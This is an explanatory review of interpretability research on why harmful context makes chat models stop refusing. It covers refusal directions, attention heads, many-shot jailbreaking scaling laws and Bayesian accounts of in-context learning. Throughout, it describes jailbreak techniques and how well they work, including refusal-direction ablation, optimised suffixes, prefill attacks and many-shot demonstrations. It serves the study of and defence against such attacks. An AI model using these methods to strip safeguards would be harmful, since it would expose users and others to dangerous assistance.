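# Why harmful context makes language models stop refusing: prompt overriding, harmful task induction and attention distraction

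## How does a model come to refuse, and how can context change that?

In a context-driven jailbreak, text placed around a harmful request makes a language model comply with a request that it refuses when asked alone. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with harmful activities such as violence, fraud and making weapons, and the models mostly refuse when asked plainly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), three open chat models refused 96 to 100 percent of a standard set of harmful instructions. When the same request comes after a long run of examples or inside a story, models sometimes stop refusing, even though the wording of the request is the same.

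Context only sometimes turns a refusal into an answer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) started from about 10,000 attack attempts and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are small models from 2023 and 2024. Most of the internal evidence on refusal comes from open models of roughly this kind, because researchers need a model's weights to study its internals.

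There are three competing explanations for why harmful context makes a model stop refusing. The context may outweigh the rule against answering, teach the model a task that includes answering, or draw attention away from the harm. To see how any of these could be true, we need to know what happens inside a model when it refuses.

### The kinds of context

The simplest kind of context to describe is the demonstration, an example exchange placed before the request. A harmful compliance demonstration shows a harmful request being answered, and a benign one shows an ordinary question and its answer. Demonstrations draw on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input and continue it without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word will probably translate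 that too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, lists a known mechanism for part of this, the induction head circuit. One component marks each token with the token before it, and a second finds the last place where the current token occurred and copies what came next. Researchers disagree about whether models pick up the pattern "harmful question, helpful answer" in the same way.

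A role-play frame assigns the model a character or declares the exchange to be fiction. Earlier conversation turns can also lead a model to stop refusing, when the dialogue moves gradually towards a subject it would have declined at the start. Long unrelated text consists of pages of harmless material, with no examples or role. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens added after the request. An automatic search tries out many strings and keeps whatever makes an agreeable reply more likely. The result often reads as nonsense, which is hard to reconcile with the view that context works only through its meaning.

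Real attacks combine these mechanisms. A prompt with several hundred demonstrations is also very long, so an experimenter who wants to know whether its length or its content made the model stop refusing has to hold one of them fixed.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, thousands of numbers long in models of this size. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, is a stack of layers, and every layer adds two things to that vector:

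$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention output is added but before its MLP output is. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Because each component adds its output to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the original token's vector and every later contribution, so a researcher can ask how much of a refusal came from each component.

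Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. This is important for refusal, because the harmful word sits at one position and the reply starts at another. Each attention head, one of several units working in parallel in a layer, computes a query vector $q_i$ for the position that is gathering information and a key vector $k_j$ for every position it can draw on. The softmax formula turns their match into attention weights:

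$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors, and the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head then collects information from each position in proportion to its weight.

So tokens compete for attention weight. Suppose a harmful word has a match score of 3 and ten other tokens have a score of 0. The harmful word gets a weight of about 0.67. With a thousand other tokens and the same scores, it gets about 0.02. Real heads need not behave this way, because a harmful word with a score of 10 would keep a weight of about 0.96 even among the thousand. We would have to measure the relevant heads to know whether long contexts really make them give harmful words too little weight.

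### How researchers test what causes what

Researchers interfere with a model while it runs to test whether its refusals depend on a particular component, because a component can be active whenever the model refuses even if the refusal doesn't depend on it.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. For example, a researcher might take a value from the run in which the model refused the plain request, insert it into the run with the jailbreak context, and check whether the refusal returns. Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero to see which behaviour breaks. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to see which behaviour appears. As Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablation gives evidence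 on whether it is necessary.

### A refusal, step by step

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, traced how six open models process short harmful requests with no surrounding context. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, which is dangerous in one prompt and harmless in the other. They looked for "harmful detection heads", attention heads that, at the last token of the prompt, give more weight to the dangerous word than to its harmless replacement. These heads are mostly in the early and middle layers. Their output reaches a set of MLP neurons, which take no input from other token positions and so can only strengthen or reshape a signal already present at their own. Later "refusal heads" then push the output towards refusal as the model produces its reply.

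To test the chain, Chu and colleagues zeroed up to 5 percent of the attention heads and up to 3 percent of the neurons, starting with the most safety-related, and compared the results with random removals of the same size. Removing the detection heads weakened the contribution of the refusal heads further down the chain, and removing the neurons weakened it more. When they instead amplified all three sets of components, the share of safe responses under an optimised-suffix attack rose from 43.2 to 69.7 percent, averaged over the six models.

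*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports a similar split between attention and MLPs across more models. In all 36 model versions, information about harm was easier to read from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, and in all 18 instruction-tuned versions the MLPs contributed more to the refusal signal than attention did. In patching experiments, changing early attention shifted the final refusal signal, and restoring the later MLP outputs undid much more of that shift than restoring later attention did.

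Findings differ somewhat on what the MLPs contribute. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that MLPs push towards refusal about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, while the push from attention heads depends on the content. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports that late MLPs respond specifically to harm. The two papers use different measures, so they could both be correct. Either way, information about harm reaches the end of the prompt through attention, which gives surrounding text at least one plausible way to interfere.

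A few formatting tokens between the user's last word and the model's reply mark the end of the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens but left the request intact, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama-2-Chat-7B, from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2-Instruct-7B, and from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama-3-Instruct-8B. Apparently these models do some of the processing that leads to refusal at tokens that carry no content of their own. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the signal for harm is separate from the signal for refusal.

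At the last prompt position, the model converts the final residual vector into a probability for every possible next token and selects one. Later tokens build on the opening, whether it is an apology or the start of a helpful answer, so a reply that opens with an apology generally continues as a refusal. A context may therefore be able to prevent a refusal by changing only the first few tokens.

Some evidence complicates this picture. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a failed search for a compact refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zeroing single heads, or even a whole layer of attention, left refusal at or near 100 percent. In a 14-billion-parameter model, removing attention made a real difference only in the first layer, and that test used just 16 prompts. These results suggest that other parts of the model can sustain refusal when one is removed. They don't flatly contradict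 Chu and colleagues, who removed many heads at once and got their larger effect from the neurons, which this search did not touch. In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the outcome can still change after the end of the user's prompt. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that the refusal signal in these models collapses at the final tokens before the answer, and that a small fraction of heads work strongly against refusal.

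### The refusal direction

Much of this research relies on one measuring instrument. Run a model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the residual stream at a fixed layer and at a position near the end of the prompt, and subtract the averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The resulting vector $r$ is the refusal direction, and scaling it to length 1 gives $\hat r$. Steering adds a multiple of $\hat r$ to the stream, giving $h + \alpha \hat r$. Directional ablation removes the part of the stream that lies along $\hat r$, giving $h - (\hat r \cdot h)\hat r$. For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and the refusal direction is the first axis, ablation leaves (0, 4).

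In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, that adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests and removing it made them answer harmful ones. It was surprising that such a simple change could control a behaviour developers had put in by extensive training, and most later work on jailbreak mechanisms starts from this finding.

The term "refusal direction" can refer to somewhat different vectors in different papers, depending on which prompts are compared and at which token the vector is read. Harmful and harmless prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, so subtracting their averages captures both differences. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula but averages over refused and non-refused prompts instead, and reads the vector at the last prompt token in one model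 and at the fifth from the end in another.

Ablating the refusal direction can affect more than refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that ablating it in Gemma 2 2B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 55.8 to 47.8. Ablating a direction optimised to leave harmless behaviour unchanged lowered the score by about half as much.

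Their larger claim is that one direction is too few. Using an optimisation procedure in place of averages, they looked for refusal cones, sets of the form

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

in which the $b_i$ are perpendicular vectors and every combination (apart from zero) should work as a refusal direction. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although in the Qwen 2.5 family the weakest directions in a cone got markedly worse as dimensions were added. They also found directions that barely affect one another when ablated, which suggests separate mechanisms. An optimised suffix could suppress one of these, and the suffixes that did so jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time. All the directions came from optimising on the same target replies, a limitation the authors acknowledge. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional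 Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, has since found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in reasoning models as well.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refused requests, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed considerably, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 perpendicular). Yet steering along any of them made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Ablation results, however, varied widely. On a pool of refused prompts from all categories, ablating one category's direction turned anywhere from none to 73.5 percent of refusals into non-refusals, depending on the category and the model. Ablating a direction computed from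 a mixture of all 11 categories turned 69.5 to 87.1 percent into non-refusals.

These results are compatible because a single direction can be enough to control safety refusals without being all there is to them, as Barez and colleagues also warn. Wang and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to reliably control refusals that come from safety training in two models, and that any of several different directions worked. When the system had been instructed to refuse everything, even five dimensions were not enough. In a context-driven jailbreak, a drop along the refusal direction is therefore good evidence that the context has weakened refusal, but if there is no drop, the context may still have weakened refusal in a way that nobody measured.

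### When does a reply count as a jailbreak?

The simplest way to score a reply is to search it for stock refusal phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot". Zhao and colleagues do this, and count every reply without such a phrase as a non-refusal. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. This measure tends to overstate compliance, because a reply with none of the listed phrases can still be useless, off topic or harmlessly vague, or can refuse in other words.

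The attack success rate is stricter because it counts only replies whose content a judge, usually another language model, rates as harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues use such a judge to score jailbreaks, and use phrase matching only to check whether harmless requests now get refusals. Suppose that 40 of 100 harmful requests produce no refusal, but 15 of those replies are gibberish and 5 are bland generalities. The compliance rate is 40 percent and the attack success rate is 20 percent. Someone who compares the compliance rate from one experiment with the attack success rate from another could easily mistake the difference between the two measures for an effect of context.

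Interventions inside the model make the problem worse, because a damaged model can appear to comply. Wang and colleagues therefore count an intervention as successful only if the reply is also coherent. In the failed circuit search in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, some ablations brought the refusal score down to zero and looked like jailbreaks on that metric alone, but the replies turned out to be incoherent. With all of its attention removed, the model produced the same string of nonsense for every prompt.

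## What do the three explanations claim, and where do their predictions differ?

The three explanations place the failure at different steps between the model reading the harmful words and refusing. According to attention distraction, too little information about the harm, or about the rule against answering, reaches the end of the prompt. According to prompt overriding, the information gets there, but a push to comply outweighs it. According to harmful task induction, the model infers from the context that its task is to answer harmful questions, and does so.

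Part of this contrast appeared in earlier work. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) considered whether a jailbreak weakens the model's internal signal of harm or strengthens its aim of being helpful until the model complies with a prompt it has identified as harmful.

### Prompt overriding

According to the prompt overriding explanation, the context adds text that favours answering. The model still detects the harm and the rule against answering, but the added text outweighs both when the model selects its first tokens, so it complies.

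The explanation has two readings because the rule can come from two places. A developer can set the model's behaviour with a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, which can include an instruction to refuse dangerous requests. On the system-prompt reading, the context overrides that instruction. On the trained-default reading, it overrides the tendency to refuse that the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights and works even without a system prompt.

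Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue for the trained-default reading in *JBShield*. They pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtract the internal vectors at the last token, and extract the main direction of difference, which they call the toxic concept. The same procedure applied to jailbreak prompts and plain harmful prompts gives a "jailbreak concept", which aligns with words like "sure" and "yes". On their account, the model recognises the toxic concept in both kinds of prompt, but in jailbreak prompts the jailbreak concept overrides it. However, prompts with and without a jailbreak context always differ somehow, so the procedure would return some direction whatever the mechanism was. A task the model had picked up from examples could also look like a jailbreak concept.

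Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, describe a competition between attention heads that favor continuing the text and heads that favor refusing. They zero the most influential heads during a jailbreak, and call a head a safety head if this raises the attack success rate and a continuation head if it lowers it. They trace the conflict to training, since a model first learns to continue any text plausibly and only later learns to decline some requests. This is therefore a form of overriding, in which the trained tendency to continue text overrides the trained default of refusing.

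It is less clear where the weighing happens. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and leaves the prompt alone. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* points out that the prompt then contains no jailbreak concept that could override anything, and locates the computation of refusal at the start of the reply. Overriding can explain prefill attacks only if the weighing happens there.

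### Harmful task induction

In harmful task induction, the model infers a task from examples or a description in the context and applies it to the new request. Refusal fails when the model infers the task. The inferred task doesn't include the rule to refuse harmful requests, so nothing has to override that rule when the model responds.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and the model continues the pattern when it gets a new question. A role-play prompt could have a similar effect without examples if the model infers that it is playing a character who answers everything.

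Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, turn this into a formula. They treat the model as a mixture of a safe mode $s$ and a harmful mode $h$. Before any context, the harmful mode has probability $\lambda$, which safety training makes small but not zero. Each demonstration $d_i$ is then evidence about the mode. After $k$ demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the harmful mode as

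$$L_k = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k, \qquad w_i = \log p_h(d_i) - \log p_s(d_i)$$

where $p_h(d_i)$ and $p_s(d_i)$ are the probabilities of the $i$-th demonstration in the harmful and the safe mode, given the demonstrations before it. A demonstration adds to the sum if it is likelier in the harmful mode and subtracts from it if it is likelier in the safe mode. This is what they call posterior reweighting.

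Small amounts of evidence can add up to a sharp change in behaviour. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.001, so the log-odds start at about −6.9, and each harmful demonstration adds 0.5. The probability of the harmful mode is then about 52 percent after 14 demonstrations and about 96 percent after 20. If ten benign demonstrations are added to the original 14 and each subtracts 0.2, the probability drops to about 13 percent.

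Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a related law for the probability that the model gives to the next example after it has seen $n$ examples of the same task:

$$p(n) = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

$P^+$ is the probability that the demonstrated task gives to its own examples, $P^-$ is the probability that the alternatives give them, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the starting probabilities of the demonstrated task and the alternatives, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. If $P^+$ is larger than $P^-$, the result approaches $P^+$ as $n$ grows, however small $\rho^+$ is. So if safety training only lowers $\rho^+$, enough examples will bring the behaviour back. Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that training had only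 lowered $\rho^+$.

Neither formula specifies which task the model infers. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) sets out three possibilities. If the model learns only that the assistant complies, the total number of demonstrations should matter, and benign ones should work as well as harmful ones. If the model learns nothing from benign demonstrations because it already answers harmless questions, only the number of harmful ones should matter. Or both kinds may matter, with benign ones either raising or lowering harmful compliance. Dai and Patel call the lowering "dilution", which is unrelated to the dilution of attention.

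The formulas also don't specify how the model internally represents what it learns from the examples. One candidate is a task vector. As Dai and Patel recount, Hendel and colleagues argued in 2023 that models often compress examples into a single vector that doesn't depend on the question that follows. A model given such a vector should be able to perform the task without the examples.

### Attention distraction

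In attention distraction, the context adds tokens that compete for attention weight, so the heads that should carry information about the harm or the rule to the end of the prompt carry too little of it. The later steps towards refusal may work normally, but the signal they receive is too weak to trigger a refusal. This explanation also has two readings, depending on whether the harm or the rule loses attention.

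On the request reading, the harmful request itself loses it. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measure this for each head by adding up the attention weights that the last input token gives to the words of the request. Call this sum $p$. The attention rate is

$$\mathrm{ar} = \frac{p_{\text{during the attack}}}{p_{\text{before the attack}}}$$

If the request gets 20 percent of a head's attention when sent alone and 6 percent inside the jailbreak, the rate is 0.3. They call a falling rate attention slipping.

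Attention weights show where a head looks, but they leave out how much it brings back from each place. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, therefore measure contributions. Let $y$ be the total attention output at the last token before the reply, and $y_T$ the part that comes from some stretch of text $T$. Its dominance is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

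For example, if $y$ is (4, 0), a suffix that contributes (3, 1) has a dominance score of 0.75, and a request that contributes (1, −1) has a score of 0.25. The scores for all parts of the text add up to 1. Ben-Tov and colleagues say that an optimised suffix hijacks the context when its score is much higher than the others. Hijacking is partly distraction, because the request's contribution shrinks, but the suffix also adds a large contribution of its own, which may push towards compliance.

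On the instruction reading, the safety instruction loses attention. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this attention dilution in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They derive that when examples add $L_F$ tokens to an instruction of $L_0$ tokens, the instruction's share of attention falls roughly in proportion to $L_0/(L_0+L_F)$. A 40-token instruction followed by 360 tokens of examples would get about a tenth of the attention, if all the tokens match the query about equally well.

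This reading of distraction is easy to confuse with the system-prompt reading of overriding, because in both the model acts against its system prompt. In overriding, information from the system prompt's instruction reaches the end of the prompt but is outweighed there, whereas in distraction very little of that information reaches the end.

The distraction could come from the sheer amount of text, or only from text that competes for the same attention heads. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested retrieval tasks, where a model has to find a fact in a long input, and found that neutral filler reduced accuracy only a little while competing content reduced it a lot. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of guardrail models that screen text for safety, found that unsafe passages lost attention to surrounding text, but not when the extra length came from repeating the passage itself. If refusal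 works the same way, a long context should cause distraction only when its content competes with the request or the instruction.

### What each explanation predicts

No paper published by late 2026 appears to have tested all three explanations, overriding, induction and distraction, against one another. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026), for example, lists separate signals for harm and refusal, competing heads, and safety training that mostly affects the first tokens of a reply, but does not compare how well each explains the same jailbreak. Dai and Patel come closest, but their rival hypotheses are about what demonstrations teach, which is mostly a dispute within induction.

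The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation predicts for six tests. "Shared" marks a prediction that another explanation in the same row also makes.

| Test | Prompt overriding | Harmful task induction | Attention distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations in place of benign ones | More compliance (shared) | More compliance (shared) | Little difference at equal length |
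| Meaningless text of equal length in place of demonstrations | Refusal holds (shared) | Refusal holds (shared) | Compliance still rises |
| Removing a system prompt that contains a safety rule | Context adds less if it was beating that rule (shared); adds as much as before if it was beating the trained default (shared) | Context adds as much as before (shared) | Context adds less if the instruction was losing attention (shared); adds as much as before if the request was (shared) |
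| Harmful examples last instead of first | More compliance if later text weighs more | No change in the simplest formula (shared) | No change if only the amount of text counts (shared) |
| Restoring attention to the request | Little effect (shared) | Little effect (shared) | Refusal returns if the request had lost attention |
| Transplanting a task vector into a run with the plain request | Refusal holds (shared) | Model complies | Refusal holds (shared) |

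Distraction is the easiest of the three explanations to test because its predictions differ from the other two in three rows of the table. Overriding and induction agree in those rows because both depend on what the context means. But the simple predictions can fail for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. For example, harmful demonstrations resemble the harmful request, so they may compete with it for attention more strongly than benign ones do. Distraction would then also predict that harmful and benign demonstrations have different effects.

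Meaningless text may not separate the three explanations cleanly, even though it contains no task to infer and nothing that conflicts with the rule. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that such text can work as well as harmful examples, but the main runs also included a role instruction, which could have supplied a task or an override. The distraction explanation also predicts little effect from meaningless filler if only competing content takes attention away.

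Removing the system prompt distinguishes the readings better than it distinguishes the explanations. Removing a safety rule may itself raise compliance, so the test has to compare how much the context raises compliance with and without the rule. If the context raises it much less without the rule, the rule was probably part of what failed, but the context could have either outweighed it or drawn the model's attention away from it.

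The order of examples is a weak test for distinguishing induction from distraction. The law that Arora and colleagues derive assumes identical examples and depends only on their number, so it can't account for effects of order. Dai and Patel found in three of their four models that harmful examples had more effect when they came last, which counts against that simple form of induction. Induction in general can still explain the result, because a model may learn more from recent examples, and the posterior formula lets the weight of each demonstration depend on the ones before it. Distraction can also explain it if the relevant heads attend more to recent tokens.

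If increasing attention to the request restored refusal, that would be good evidence for distraction, provided nothing else changed. But a head's attention weights sum to 1, so increasing attention to the request reduces attention to other text. If that text includes the demonstrations, refusal might return because the model has stopped learning from them. Hu and colleagues propose a defence that sharpens attention over the whole prompt, but they acknowledge that it may concentrate attention on the jailbreak text instead of the request.

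The task vector test is the only one in the table where induction predicts a different result from both other explanations. A clean vector is hard to get because one recorded after harmful demonstrations may contain a component that directly suppresses refusal as well as a summary of the task. If it does, overriding would also predict that the model complies.

The prompt overriding explanation differs from both others only in its prediction about the order of examples, which is its weakest prediction. Stronger evidence for it would have to come from the model's internals, showing that the model represented both the harm and the rule and still complied.

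### Why more than one explanation can be true

A model has to attend to examples to learn from them. If several hundred demonstrations attract a lot of attention, the request will usually get a smaller share, so harmful task induction also predicts some attention slipping. A fall in the attention rate is therefore weak evidence for distraction until someone shows that it caused the model to stop refusing.

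The task a model learns from the context may itself override the rule. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues write that a jailbreak succeeds when the evidence in the context outweighs the model's prior bias towards safety. This bias is the same thing as the trained default. In their formula, induction is the build-up of evidence for compliance, which overrides the default when it outweighs the bias.

A model can learn from the examples in its context and still refuse. Dai and Patel put the same opening word in every example answer and found that Llama-3.1-8B copied it in 86.9 percent of its refusals, which shows that the model had picked something up from the examples even when it declined.

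Different explanations can also apply to different parts of one prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues use both induction and distraction to explain how harmless examples affect a safety prompt. They argue that examples of good behaviour make the model safer when the prompt gives it a role, such as a safe assistant, because the examples are further evidence for that role. When the prompt states a task, such as refusing harmful requests, they argue that the same examples draw the model's attention away from that task.

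Different jailbreaks may also work in different ways. *HARC* (2026) reports a role-play attack that suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact, as overriding would predict. It also reports a code-based attack that suppressed both signals, which fits distraction better. For any particular jailbreak, though, the explanations still differ on which step someone would have to repair to restore refusal.

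## Do harmful examples teach the model a task?

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduced task vectors in research unrelated to safety. Suppose a prompt lists several countries, each followed by its capital, and a researcher records a vector from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The researcher then inserts that vector into a run whose prompt contains only a new country. If the model answers with the capital, the vector has supplied the task without the examples. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Todd and colleagues and others traced such vectors to particular attention heads and called their combined output a function vector. When researchers erase that output, in-context learning collapses.

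*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful if the model does about as well with the vector alone as with the examples, and better than with neither.

According to harmful task induction, examples can teach a model the task "answer harmful requests" just as they can teach it "name the capital". This task would be unusual because the model needs no new skill and only has to stop refusing. In an early test, *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that examples could undo safety training in Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, two small open models, but not in Llama models. Examples made harmful output more likely in the Llama models too, but the probability levelled off and the models stayed safe even with a very large number of examples.

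### Many-shot jailbreaking

In 2023, developers greatly increased the amount of text their models could take in, which made room for far more examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) placed up to hundreds of demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests before a final harmful request. On several kinds of harmful request, five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits like psychopathy, about 128 demonstrations were enough for the attack to work on all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The share of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

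Anil and colleagues also measured the probability of particular harmful responses, which can reveal a change long before the model starts to give them. The average negative log-probability followed a power law in the number of demonstrations $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n)] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower value means the response is more likely. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the floor it approaches as $n$ grows. If $K$ is 0, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with intercept $C$ and slope $\alpha$.

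For example, suppose a response has a negative log-probability of 8 after one demonstration, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. Its probability is about 0.03 percent. Each fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the negative log-probability, so the probability rises to about 2 percent after 4 demonstrations, 14 percent after 16 and 61 percent after 256.

Safety training mostly changed the intercept. Anil and colleagues measured the curve during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and during reinforcement learning, which rewards it for giving them. Both made harmful responses less likely when the prompt contained few demonstrations, but neither reduced the exponent. In the example above, if training doubled $C$, the attacker would need 64 demonstrations instead of 16 to reach 14 percent. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but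 an attacker can fit the extra demonstrations into a long one.

They then trained models to give harmless responses to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations. The exponent still barely changed. But after enough of this training, putting examples of harmless answers in the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely, presumably because the model already gave them by default. So an example may only have an effect if it shows the model something it doesn't already do.

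Anil and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking and in-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, follow power laws of the same form. Larger models learned faster from the examples in both cases. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. The evidence is fairly weak, since many different processes produce power laws. They described two simplified mechanisms that would do so, but did not test whether either operates in real models.

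In a more informative experiment, they asked the model for help with deception after showing it demonstrations from other harmful topics. The attack failed when all the demonstrations concerned discrimination. When the demonstrations came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as when the topics matched. The prompts had comparable numbers of demonstrations, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. We would expect this result if the model were inferring a rule, because examples from many topics are better evidence for "answer harmful requests in general" than examples from one.

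One result from their tests of defences fits less well with the idea that the model simply weighs examples of compliance against examples of refusal. With 205 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 61 percent of the deception requests. Putting examples of refusals in front of the prompt lowered this only to 54 percent, but adding a written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2 percent. If the model were only weighing examples, a short warning would have to count for as much as a great many of them. The warning could instead work differently, for example by reminding the model of a rule it learned in training.

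### Examples as evidence

The Bayesian version of harmful task induction explains why training could change the starting point and leave the speed of learning alone. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the assistant in this conversation answers harmful requests, and $R$ the hypothesis that it refuses them. After a set of demonstrations $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(D)}, \qquad P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

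Dividing one by the other cancels $P(D)$. If we also split $D$ into its individual demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_k$, we get

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(R)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(d_i \mid d_1, \dots, d_{i-1}, A)}{P(d_i \mid d_1, \dots, d_{i-1}, R)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which safety training makes small. Each fraction in the product is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better $A$ predicts that demonstration than $R$ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum of evidence from the previous section.

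Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000 and every harmful compliance demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 2. After 10 demonstrations the odds are about 1 to 1,000. After 20 they are about even, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. After 25 they are about 34 to 1, or 97 percent. So a model could appear safe through the first dozen examples and comply almost every time by the twenty-fifth. If further training made the prior odds a thousand times smaller, only about ten more demonstrations would offset the change.

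But a likelihood ratio of 2 is surprisingly low, because a well-trained assistant hardly ever answers harmful requests. If the probability of such an answer is 1 percent under $R$ and nearly 100 percent under $A$, the ratio is about 100, and three demonstrations should bring the odds to even. Yet five had no effect on Claude 2.0. If the Bayesian account is right, either the prior odds are far lower than one in a million or each demonstration shifts the odds much less in models than it would for an ideal reasoner.

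Benign demonstrations can raise the odds, lower them or leave them unchanged. The table shows the effect of adding ten benign demonstrations to 20 harmful ones, which alone give roughly even odds.

| Likelihood ratio of each benign demonstration | Probability of $A$ after ten of them | Effect of benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 percent | They count as much as harmful ones |
| 1.1 | 73 percent | They add a little to compliance |
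| 1 | 51 percent | They have no effect |
| 0.9 | 27 percent | They reduce compliance |

The ratio depends on which alternatives the model is comparing. If it compares an assistant that answers everything with one that refuses only harmful requests, both are equally likely to give a helpful answer to a harmless question, and the ratio is 1. If the cautious assistant also refuses many harmless requests, a helpful answer is less likely from it, and the ratio is above 1. But if the alternative to a safe assistant is a character that prefers harmful subjects, an ordinary conversation about cooking is less likely with that character, and the ratio is below 1. The formula allows all three ratios, so it can't predict the effect of benign examples until someone measures the ratio.

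### How well does the formula predict behaviour?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of the formula in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. For $N$ examples that all show the same behaviour, and a steering vector of strength $m$ that promotes it, the log-odds of the behaviour are

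$$\log \text{odds} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, $a$ is the effect of steering, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\delta$ is the rate at which extra examples lose value. Suppose $b$ is −6, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5. Without steering, the odds become even at 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

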